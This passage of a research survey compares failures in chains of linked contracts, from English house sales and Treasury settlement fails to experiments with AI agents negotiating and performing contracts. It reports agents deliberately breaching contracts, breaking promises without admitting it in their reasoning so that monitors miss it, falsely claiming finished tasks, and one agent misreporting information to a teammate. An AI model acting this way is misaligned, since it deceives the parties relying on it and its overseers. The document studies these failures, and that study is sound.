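The government says people should be able to withdraw if the collapse of their own chain forces them to. The Conveyancing Association's model agreement has optional clauses that return the deposit of a buyer who cannot exchange contracts on the sale of their current home, or of a seller who cannot exchange contracts on a replacement.

In the chain from the housing data, Nina is buying Omar's flat, Omar is buying Priya's house, and Priya is buying Quentin's cottage. Suppose the prices are £200,000, £300,000 and £400,000, and anyone who leaves a contract without a valid reason owes the other side 1% of its price. Nina withdraws, and the other two sales then fail. The table shows how much each household gains or loses in penalties alone.

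| Nina's reason and the rule | Nina | Omar | Priya | Quentin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind; exception for collapsed chains | −£2,000 | +£2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes her mind; no such exception | −£2,000 | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | +£4,000 |
| Has a valid reason; exception for collapsed chains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a valid reason; no such exception | 0 | −£3,000 | −£1,000 | +£4,000 |

The exception protects Omar and Priya from penalties for a break they didn't cause. However, it lets the break spread along the chain without anyone compensating Priya or Quentin for their wasted legal and survey fees. Omar keeps all of Nina's £2,000, even if Priya lost more than he did.

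Without the exception, Omar owes Priya £3,000 whatever Nina's reason was. If Nina was seriously ill and owes nothing, most of the loss falls on Omar because he happens to be next to her in the chain. The amounts also have little to do with the harm each household suffers. If Quentin, rather than Nina, had changed his mind, the same rule would have left Omar and Priya each £1,000 better off.

The exception also gives people less reason to repair a chain. Omar still wants to move, but he no longer loses £3,000 if he fails to find another buyer or a bridging loan in time. One compromise would be to allow the exception only after a household has had a fixed period to look for a replacement, but Priya and Quentin would then have to wait longer to learn whether their sale would go ahead.

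Nina could instead compensate the whole chain, as the departing firm does in the economic model. The Conveyancing Association asks how this would work for someone who has lost their job and withdraws from both a sale and a purchase. It suggests investigating insurance, but notes that people who pay only a premium have little incentive to stay. It also wants everyone in a chain to use the same contract wording. The roadmap does not settle how compensation should move along a chain.

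Disputes could be hard to resolve because the expert may have to find out which transaction in the chain failed first. Suppose Priya decides she no longer wants the cottage and lets that purchase fail, then tells Omar that she can't sell because she has nowhere to go. Omar would need evidence from a transaction he wasn't part of. AI agents could keep better records of who withdrew and when, but their principals would have to agree to share those records with competitors or strangers.

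### Failed deliveries of US Treasury securities

Traders in US Treasury securities, the bonds and shorter-term debts of the American government, have long experience of chains of failed promises. A settlement fail occurs when a seller doesn't deliver a security on the agreed day. Iyer and Macchiavelli (2017), in *The Systemic Nature of Settlement Fails*, explain how one fail can lead to another:

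1. Dealer B lends a security to Dealer A for a week, and Dealer A lends it to a hedge fund.
2. The fund sells the security, hoping to buy it back more cheaply before the week ends.
3. At the end of the week, the fund cannot find the security to buy, so it fails to return it to Dealer A.
4. Unless Dealer A buys or borrows the same security elsewhere, it fails to return it to Dealer B.

Iyer and Macchiavelli used confidential weekly reports from the main dealers to measure how much of a fail each dealer passed on. From 2007 until the charge began in 2009, when a dealer failed to receive another $100 of Treasury securities, it typically failed to deliver another $90 to $100. On average, dealers did not buy or borrow securities to fill the gap.

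Large stocks of Treasury notes and bonds helped the biggest dealers absorb some fails before the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, but not afterwards. A stock of spare frames would similarly help the bicycle assembler, but the dealers' experience suggests that firms may stop using their stocks to help others during a crisis.

These figures do not prove that every fail to receive caused the matching fail to deliver. Both kinds of fail may rise because a dealer trades heavily in a scarce security. The analysis controls for shocks that affect all dealers in a given week, but not for every difference in what they trade.

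### How the 2009 charge works

*The Introduction of the TMPG Fails Charge for U.S. Treasury Securities* (Garbade, Keane and colleagues, 2010) traces delivery failures to a market custom that let sellers deliver on a later day at the original price, without a penalty. Late sellers mainly lost the interest they would have earned on the payment, so they had little reason to hurry when interest rates were low.

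In 1986, when short-term rates were about 6.75%, dealers who couldn't borrow a scarce bond bought it at a high price, and the episode was brief. In 2003, when rates were about 1%, settlement fails persisted for months. Two episodes are too few to prove that incentives caused the difference, but it is what we would expect from them.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers became insolvent in September 2008, short-term rates fell towards zero. Owners of Treasury securities grew reluctant to lend them, which made fails even more common. From 9 to 22 October, fails averaged $379 billion a day.

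The Treasury Market Practices Group, a private-sector body that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sponsors, recommended a charge for trades agreed from 1 May 2009. It has since updated the recommendation. In the original version, a seller who delivered late owed the buyer

P × (d/360) × max(3 − r, 0)/100,

where P is the payment due, d is the number of days late and r is the Federal Reserve's target interest rate in percent. If a $10 million delivery is three days late and the target rate is 1%, the seller owes about $1,667. The lower the interest rate, the higher the charge, so lost interest and the charge together cost the seller at least about 3% a year.

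Unlike the planned English contracts, the charge has no exception for a seller whose own supplier has failed. In an example from Garbade and colleagues, an investor who cannot deliver a security because another seller has not delivered it still owes the charge, but can claim from that seller. DTCC's *DVP fail management* describes how a clearing house can automate this by charging the firm that fails to deliver and passing the money to the firm that did not receive the security.

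If the amounts and dates match, Dealer A therefore receives from the hedge fund what it owes to Dealer B. Dealer A still has a reason to stop the fail from spreading. If it borrows the security elsewhere and delivers it to Dealer B, it no longer owes a charge but can still collect one from the fund, so it gains whenever borrowing costs less than the charge.

### What happened to the fails

Fails averaged a little over $14.4 billion a day in the first four months of 2009 and $4.2 billion a day from the start of the charge to July 2010, a fall of about 71%. Interest rates were just above zero in both periods, so they don't explain the drop. But fails had already fallen about 96% from their October 2008 peak before the charge began, as the crisis eased. Dealers had also known about the proposal since November 2008 and may have started to prepare early.

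Iyer and Macchiavelli provide a better test by comparing Treasuries with government-backed mortgage securities, which had no such charge until 2012. The table shows the share of any change in fails to receive that dealers passed on.

| Type of security | From Lehman's collapse to April 2009 | Year from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, with a charge from May 2009 | 90% | 83% |
| Mortgage securities, without a charge | 91% | 104% |

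Iyer and Macchiavelli attribute the Treasury improvement to the charge but call it marginal. If the two estimates are independent, the drop of 7 percentage points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Relative to mortgage securities, Treasuries improved by about 20 points, or nearly two standard errors. But most of that difference came from the increase for mortgage securities, which something unrelated to the charge could have caused.

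A modest drop in the share of a fail that each dealer passes on could matter in a long chain. If each dealer passes on 90%, $59 of a $100 fail remains after five dealers. At 83%, $39 remains. This assumes that every dealer passes on the average share, although some probably pass on everything and others nothing.

The charge did not end large outbreaks of settlement fails. *Measuring Settlement Fails* (Fleming, Keane and colleagues, 2014) reports that fails in June 2014 reached their highest level since the charge was introduced. *What Explains the June Spike in Treasury Settlement Fails?* (Fleming, Keane and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the June fails to successive fails in several benchmark securities. A charge of 3% a year can make it worthwhile to borrow a scarce security, but it does not increase the supply of that security.

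Treasury securities are unusually well suited to a standard charge because every unit of a particular bond is identical. A dealer can replace a missing one with any other and pass on a charge at the same rate. In the bicycle order, the assembler can't borrow made-to-order frames overnight, and the loss from a late delivery differs from firm to firm.

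## Experiments in which AI agents negotiate and perform contracts

The records of kidney donors, house buyers and bond dealers show how linked promises fail, but not how often AI agents will keep their promises. Researchers have started to measure this in controlled experiments, mostly on contracts between two parties. Each such contract would be just one of the linked contracts in the bicycle order.

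### Reaching a deal

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller does not. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds.

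In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gain, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu compare this with the 1.25 rounds that agreement takes in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on given what it knows.

The harm from delay depends on how much value a deal loses with each extra round. Each agent was told that every extra round would reduce the deal's value to its own side by between 10% and 60%. On those terms, delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the available gain. Two agents can finish a round in seconds, so the result is more relevant to slower processes, such as those in which a manager has to approve every offer. In a chain, neighbouring firms would also have to keep their own offers open in the meantime.

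The buyer's share of the gain varied by provider. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received 79% when it bought from Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-Max received 61% when they swapped roles.

Liang and Xu call the patience settings the strongest influence on the division because those settings account for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their calculation explains. However, the calculation leaves out the provider and explains only about 15% of the total variation, so the differences between individual deals mostly have other causes.

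An uneven division matters in a chain because it affects which firms will want to leave. Each bicycle firm was supposed to earn 10. If a frame builder earned only 4 because its agent bargained badly, it would leave for any outside offer above 4, unless it had to pay a penalty.

Some agents accepted contracts that would lose their side money, despite instructions to reject such deals. When models bargained with copies of themselves, this happened in 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest model from each provider, 0.6% for the mid-range models and none for the strongest. Nearly all the cases involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that answer without a separate reasoning step. In most cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker agents. This check is easy to add when a single formula gives the profit.

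### A catering contract with unreliable supplies

Profit is harder to predict when a contract runs for weeks and supplies are uncertain. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues built a test of this problem, called ContractSim, and ran it on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A customer with $200 wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two agents negotiate for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks, six for payments and five for production. They cannot communicate or renegotiate after signing.

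ContractSim has six versions of this task. In the hardest, the caterer starts with only $20. Mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal probability, and the prices of the other ingredients vary less. The caterer pays for everything it orders but receives between half and all of it. Up to two units of each ingredient then spoil before the next order. The customer doesn't know any of these odds.

Sajja and colleagues compare the models with programs that follow exact definitions of rational behaviour:

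- **The rational complier** earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with a probability of at least 95%, assuming that its partner complies too.
- **The rational exploiter** does whatever pays best against a partner that always complies. If the customer pays on schedule regardless, the exploiting caterer delivers nothing.
- **The rational conditional complier** behaves like the complier until its partner breaches, then stops performing.

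The complying caterer's program works backwards from the last week. For every combination of stock, cash and prices, it calculates each possible order's expected profit and the chance that the caterer can then make all its remaining deliveries. It picks the order with the highest expected profit among those that give at least a 95% chance of making all the deliveries. If no order reaches 95%, it picks the one with the highest chance.

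Sajja and colleagues value a contract by what each side would earn on average if both were conditional compliers. A low-value contract is therefore a bad bargain even if nobody deliberately breaks it.

They also use two standards for judging negotiation. One assumes that both sides reveal everything they know, which sets an upper limit on how good a contract can be. The other is a simple program that keeps its information private, starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches.

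### Bad bargains and missing clauses

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four versions with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of customer and caterer models produced contracts that benefited both sides. In the hardest version, only three pairings did. Seven did in a version where supplies were equally unreliable but the customer valued the food more and the caterer had more cash.

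Each pairing negotiated only three times per version, so these counts could easily change if the experiment were repeated. But the simple program found mutually beneficial contracts even in the most uncertain versions, which means private information alone can't explain the models' failures.

Across all six versions, 15.1% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. Although Liang and Xu tested older models, they found only three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models from different providers, and none when those models bargained with copies of themselves. The catering task is harder because profit depends on a series of deliveries, prices and losses. A model's good record on simple contracts is therefore weak evidence about how it will judge contracts with uncertain outcomes.

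The agents also rarely planned for problems. ContractSim can evaluate clauses that let the caterer substitute dishes or make up a shortfall in the next delivery, reduce the customer's payment after a shortfall, or let one side stop if the other breaches. Such clauses can make a contract more valuable at the same level of reliability. When Sajja and colleagues told the agents to consider contingency clauses, the agents added more of them, but the contracts were hardly more likely to succeed. Apparently the agents could write these clauses but often failed to choose ones that dealt with the main risks.

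### How often the agents broke their contracts

Sajja and colleagues tested performance separately, using 180 contracts generated by their software. They ran 4,860 games, 3,240 of which paired a language model with a rational program. The table shows how often each agent broke the contract first when its partner was the conditional complier, and what share of the classified breaches were deliberate.

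| Agent | Breaches as customer | Deliberate | Breaches as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Rational conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food, when the caterer could no longer punish the breach by stopping work. It made about 83% of its payments and ended up about 6% better off than the conditional complier.

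Losses can be small even when the breach rate is high. In one contract that Sajja and colleagues reproduce, the final payment was only $6 of the $180 total. The caterer could still lose much of its profit on such a deal, since even the rational program earned only $49 on average.

Agents broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of completing them as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered food until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped because it judged that breaking the contract was cheaper.

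By contrast, about two-thirds of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it planned to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash, or didn't follow its plan. Penalties would probably be less effective against these than against deliberate breaches. The classification is uncertain, however, because one AI model made it in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

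The wording and scale of the task also affected how often some models breached first. Sajja and colleagues rewrote the hardest catering version as a hotel cleaning contract with sums 100 times as large, and as an AI hosting contract with sums 1,000 times as large, without changing the underlying game. Averaged over both roles and all types of partner, Claude Opus 5 breached first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58% to 63% and then 70%, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%. A firm that tested an agent only on small catering orders could underestimate how often it would break a large technology contract.

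### Instructions and repeat business

The agents in these games had instructions to maximise their own side's payoff and faced no court, penalty or loss of reputation, so breaking the contract was often the best way to follow their instructions. The high breach rates therefore show how agents behave when nothing holds them to a contract. A real principal would usually have to consider at least the risk of a lawsuit.

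Sajja and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one version, they told agents to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to break it. In another, they told agents that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. These changes reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect on its own.

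The earnings of customers that received both additions fell towards those of the rational complier. Caterers earned substantially less than the complier, even though it also kept nearly all its contracts, so part of their loss came from inefficient planning.

Sajja and colleagues also prove when the prospect of repeat business should be enough to make breach unprofitable. Suppose a party earns R per contract if both sides comply, T if it breaches while its partner complies, and P if both breach. Suppose too that a single breach ends cooperation permanently. If the party values each future contract at a fraction δ of the one before it, complying pays when

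δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For a customer, T is about 366, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's average result, and R is about 344, based on the conditional complier's. A customer that never trades keeps its $200, so P is 200. The threshold is therefore about 0.13, which means an agent does better by complying if it values the next contract at more than about 13% of the current one.

The proof assumes that the victim always detects a breach and can retaliate. That may hold between parties who deal directly with each other in the bicycle order, but the frame builder might work with the assembler every year and never deal with the city. Repeat business would then give the frame builder no direct reason to protect the city from a collapse.

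### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

Software can also enforce a contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a game in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. One agent holds red chips and the other holds blue, and an agent must give up a chip of the same colour to enter a square. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

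The agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing makes them keep these promises. Each of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against itself on 80 boards. On 20 of the boards, neither agent could reach the goal without the other's help.

Before moving, the agents could negotiate a contract about who would supply the chips for which squares. In one version, a program recorded the agreed squares and transferred the chips automatically. In another, the ordinary-language negotiation served as the contract, and a separate AI model read it before each move to decide whether it applied.

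On the boards where both agents needed help, they both reached the goal 79% of the time with a contract in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with one in ordinary language. The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so misreading doesn't explain the poor result with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract also covered about 2.6 squares per game, when the agents needed help with four.

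Once they had a contract, agents whose contract was in code proposed 3.0 further payment arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 for agents whose contract was in ordinary language. When agents in the ordinary-language games declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, although it didn't cover everything they needed. Agents with contracts in code cited the contract 74% of the time when they declined.

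Most models played one game per board, and these models are well behind the best now available. The results still suggest that, in the bicycle order, an assembler's agent might sign a vague contract for frames and stop looking for the parts that the contract leaves out.

Contracts in code did little to make agents keep promises that the code did not enforce. Without a contract, agents broke 32% of the promises that came due, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. With one, they broke 29%. The agents did better mainly because they made 38% fewer unenforced arrangements.

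### Unequal bargaining positions

On another 40 CT-Bench boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. A contract written in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. The agents often split the squares evenly, even though the stronger one could have demanded more.

A third type of contract let the agents share the points they earned for finishing. On the unequal boards, the deals were lopsided, and 39% of the time only one agent received points from the other. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's positions and chips, the stronger agent negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when that information was hidden.

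This complicates any plan to show every agent the whole supply chain. The information could help a frame builder's agent avoid a harmful withdrawal, but it could also strengthen the incentive to hold out.

Sharing the final reward may reduce another kind of opportunism. On some boards, one agent controlled the last squares before the goal and could abandon its partner after securing its own route. Such agents broke 30% of their promises about those squares when there was no contract and 21% when the two agents shared points. A frame builder that received part of its payment only after the city got its bicycles would have a similar reason to complete the order.

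### Broken promises outside contracts

How often a model breaks its commitments varies greatly with the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured this in repeated games. A Llama model broke about 98% of its commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but only 10% in one about a shared resource. In a game about contributing to a common fund, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the tenth.

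In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. They told each model which action it had publicly announced, then let it choose an action in private. The models chose a different action from the one announced 56.6% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same in groups of three and five.

This result doesn't measure how often agents breach contracts, because the experimenters chose the announcements, the announcements weren't binding, and some departures from them benefited the whole group. Most models usually broke their promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning, so a monitoring system that searched the reasoning for signs of intended breach would miss many cases.

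Other promises fail because the agent could never have kept them. For example, an agent might offer to report on a delivery tomorrow, even though its software runs only when someone sends it a message. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests that invited such promises. Without tools or information about their limits, four small open models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have done the task in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

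Stronger models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Even when an agent had a tool that could carry out a promise, every model sometimes made the promise and didn't use the tool. Tang and colleagues studied requests from individual users, but a firm in a supply chain that relied on such a promise would also learn too late that it hadn't been carried out.

### From one contract to a chain

The simplest way to apply these results to a chain is to multiply the rates at which promises are kept. The bicycle order has five contracts and therefore ten promises, one from each party to each contract. If each promise failed 2.8% of the time, the lowest rate that ContractSim's agents reached with changed instructions, all ten would hold about 75% of the time. At 13.1%, the highest rate, all ten would hold about 25% of the time. Both estimates depend on assumptions that a real chain would probably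 violate.

A breach of one contract may or may not prevent the next from being performed. If a city withholds its final payment after the bicycles for its hire scheme arrive, the scheme can still open, but firms further back in the supply chain may go unpaid. An experiment with only two parties records one breach in either case, so it can't show how the loss spreads to other firms.

Breaches are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose each of the five sellers used GPT-5.6 Sol and broke its contract 29% of the time, as that model did in the caterer role. All five would perform 18% of the time if their breaches were independent and 71% of the time if they always coincided. However, breaches that coincide could also make many separate chains collapse at once.

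The ContractSim results give some reason to expect such correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the last payment so regularly that it seems to have been responding to a recurring opportunity. The caterer played by Claude stopped work when its costs exceeded the remaining payments. A jump in metal prices could put several bicycle firms in that position on the same day, even if their agents ran on different models.

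None of the agents in these contract experiments could see or had to bear a loss further along a chain. GPT-5.6 Sol's customer gained about 22 by breaching, mostly at the caterer's expense. The frame builder costs the other five firms 60 when it abandons the bicycle order. An agent that knew this might be more willing to stay, or it might threaten to leave to get a better price. Experiments without third parties can't show which is more likely.

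A chain can also fail when every party keeps its contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes contracts that software can enforce, gives the example of a trip whose flight and hotel each satisfy the agreed terms but are booked for different dates. In the bicycle order, the tube maker and the frame builder could both deliver what they promised, and the frames might still not fit the assembler's wheels. Testing each contract separately would not reveal this kind of mismatch.

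*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that in group chats, larger models and models that reason before answering would drop a promise when anyone directly told them to. In a supply chain, the distributor's agent might say that it no longer needs an order, and the frame builder's agent might then abandon its promise to the assembler without checking whether the assembler agreed.

A real chain could be more reliable than the multiplied rates imply. ContractSim's agents couldn't renegotiate after a shortage or look for another supplier, and they faced no legal penalties. Real firms might fix many failures before they spread.

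Researchers could use ContractSim to test some of this by making the caterer buy its ingredients from a third agent under a similar contract. They could compare how often both contracts succeeded with the rate expected from running each contract separately. They could then add a price shock that affects both contracts, or tell the agents what a breach would cost the firm at the other end of the chain. Simulations with larger groups of agents already explore other effects that need more than two parties.

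## Many-agent simulations and AI negotiators already in use

Groups of agents can get stuck even when none of them breaks a promise. Suppose two assemblers each need frames and wheels, but there is only enough of each part for one order. If one reserves the frames and the other reserves the wheels, each waits for the part the other holds, which computer scientists call a deadlock. Researchers have begun to measure deadlocks and other group failures among language-model agents. Several of their simulations reproduce problems that a chain of contracts would also face, though none used linked contracts.

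### Deadlock at the dining table

The classic example of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five agents running on the same model on this problem. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. An agent with both forks ate and released them automatically. The agents could see only the forks beside them and, in the basic version, could not communicate. Each run lasted up to 30 steps.

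| Model | Runs per condition | Deadlocks when acting at once | Deadlocks when taking turns | Meals per step when acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

When the agents acted at the same time, a program that chose at random had the fewest deadlocks, although its lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which causes this kind of deadlock. Still, GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all produced over 40% more meals per step than the random program.

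Taking turns prevented deadlock for most models, but Claude's agents waited too often, and many of their runs ended in deadlock. GPT-5.2's agents had no deadlocks when they took turns, but not all of them ate, because the five averaged only about 3.5 meals between them in a full run.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
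|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

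Each rate comes from 20 or 30 runs, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. One round of messages probably failed because the agents all announced their plans at once and couldn't then adjust them. Three rounds let them adjust, but required four to five times as many model calls.

The fixed rule worked best for five philosophers. Half the agents reached for the left fork first and the others for the right, so they could not all end up waiting for each other in a circle. Similarly, assemblers could always reserve frames before wheels, so that an assembler that failed to get frames would not be holding wheels that another one needed. But the philosophers had no reason to break the rule, whereas an assembler might reserve scarce wheels early to keep them from a competitor.

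In a chain of contracts without backups, one agent that fails to act can make the whole order fail. The philosophers deadlock only if each holds exactly one fork, so one agent can prevent deadlock by waiting. The result for ten philosophers therefore does not mean that longer chains of contracts are safer.

### Competition for the same machines

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 kinds of group failure, mostly with a few runs of each. In one experiment, three agents compete for time on a single processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each and the next 24 cost $150 each. Each agent starts with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and receives $500 when it finishes that stage. It then goes to the back of the queue, but it can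 move one other agent to the front.

In four of six trials, the first agent, A, moved C ahead of B. A never used its power to change the order to help B, which was already next. When the move was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours and finish their jobs, and B could not afford to finish its own. When the move cost $80, A completed both stages and C completed only the first.

Huang and colleagues classify B's exclusion as a failure, but the prices make this less clear. If the agents had kept to the original queue, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours. The two remaining cheap hours would have been too few for a second stage, and nobody could have paid the $600 it cost at the higher price. The queue would have completed no jobs, while the alliance completed two, and the fee reduced that number to one. A rule against alliances in a supply chain could likewise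 protect an excluded firm while reducing the number of completed orders.

Another experiment gives five agents a shared server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each requests between two and eight units. If the requests exceed 20 in total, each agent receives

its request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units, they each get 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. The greedy agent gains 1.6 units, and the other four lose a total of 4.9. Similarly, a firm that leaves the bicycle order can gain less than its partners lose.

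Huang and colleagues ran this experiment for five rounds under each of three sets of instructions. Telling agents to prioritize avoiding overload over their own work improved the server's efficiency but did not eliminate overload, even though the agents received a report on it after every round.

### Jobs passed from agent to agent

A project can also fail because nobody wants one of its steps. Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to divide up a project's three steps. Each agent could claim one step, and some steps offered a better reward for the time they took. Half of the 18 runs ended with a step unclaimed or claimed twice.

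Three of six runs failed when the instructions vaguely told agents to consider the interests of the system. One of six failed when the instructions warned that the project would fail unless agents claimed every step. Five of six failed when agents got the same warning but one or two steps paid very badly. The bicycle order could have this problem if, for example, servicing the bicycles paid too little to attract a distributor. Real firms could raise the price of servicing, but the agents in the experiment could not change what a step paid.

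Information can also deteriorate as agents pass it on. In a third experiment, one agent interpreted a technical report, a second wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polished the text. Only the first agent saw the report. GPT-5 rated how far the advertisement had drifted from the report on a scale from 1 to 10. Over three runs for each of five products, the average ratings ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. A rating of 4 to 6 meant the advertisement left out important limits, for example by describing a device as suitable for the beach when it was waterproof only in pools. Exaggeration is common in advertising, so a specification for bicycle tubes would probably change less. But an assembler that receives a specification third-hand has the same difficulty checking it against the original.

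The agents also failed to ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked when a user gave it an ambiguous request directly, but when Huang and colleagues used it in groups that booked trips or placed trades, the first agent in each group never did. In one case, it chose between possible destinations without consulting the traveller, so the next agent received a clear instruction and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

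In another experiment, two drones explored a grid. One knew the value of each target and had to pass these values to the other. The informed drone's instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. It misreported values in all eight runs, and 56% of the values it passed on were wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret this as deliberate deception, but their worked example is inconsistent about which values were true and which the drone reported, so the evidence for the errors is stronger than the evidence for the motive. In the bicycle order, the distributor's agent would have a similar role if it were the assembler's only source of information about the city.

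### Bargaining and mediation

Huang and colleagues also tested how information about the other side affects a negotiation between a supplier and a purchaser. In one version, the product cost 70 to make and the purchaser would pay up to 150. A supplier that knew this upper limit captured as much as 68% of the possible gain. A supplier that knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative almost never reached a deal. In a second version with different prices, partial information had a less drastic effect.

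This adds a risk to the holdout problem. A frame builder might know that the assembler can't replace it but overestimate what the assembler can afford. Its agent could then insist on a price the assembler can't pay, and the whole order would fail even though both firms would have gained from a deal.

Mediation seemed to help three agents negotiate plans for a festival. Each agent represented a community with different customs. For example, one wanted a performance at midday, when another required silence. Huang and colleagues ran three ten-round negotiations with a mediator and three without, counting a score of 8 out of 10 as agreement. All three mediated groups reached that score early and stayed above it, while only one unmediated group reached it, and only in some rounds.

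The mediator also assigned the scores, so it was partly judging its own proposals. The agents had no contract to sign and nothing to lose by changing their minds. A better test for supply chains would be whether the parties signed and carried out the plan.

### Sharing plans for different conditions

Agents usually tell one another what they have decided. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Ripple Effect Protocol* that agents also say how their decisions would change if circumstances did. For example, an agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Software combines these messages from neighbouring agents into a few shared quantities, such as a target stock level, which each agent considers before its next decision.

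Chopra and colleagues tested this in the Beer Game, a standard supply-chain exercise. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a manufacturer. Each sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, and deliveries take time. A small rise in customer demand can therefore cause larger and larger orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

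The four agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and played for 20 rounds. Customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Over three to five trials, total cost averaged $7,300 when agents exchanged only their decisions and reasons, and $4,251 when they used the protocol. With the protocol, orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten.

Chopra (2026) estimates in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, an MIT Media Lab article, that a central controller with full information could have reduced the cost to $2,619. If the set-up was the same, the protocol achieved about 65% of the possible saving without a central controller.

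The article also describes a fishing game that Chopra ran with six agents, all trying to maximise their catch. During the 35 rounds, fish stocks fell from about 2,500 to below 200 both with and without the protocol. Stocks ended at 29 with ordinary messages, but with the protocol the agents reduced their fishing at about the same time and stocks recovered to 701. Total profit was also higher with the protocol, at $44,100 compared with $25,324. The article doesn't include the number of runs. In the 2025 paper's version, with 12 agents over eight seasons and five trials, the protocol delayed the collapse by about two seasons but did not prevent it.

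These results come from the protocol's designers, who assume that agents cooperate and report their intentions honestly. That assumption may not hold for firms with competing interests. A frame builder's agent could announce that it would leave the bicycle order if it received an offer above a certain amount. This could help the assembler prepare, but it could also be a bluff to get a higher price. The Beer Game also doesn't allow anyone to cancel a contract, so its costs come from shortages and excess stock rather than cancellations.

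### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

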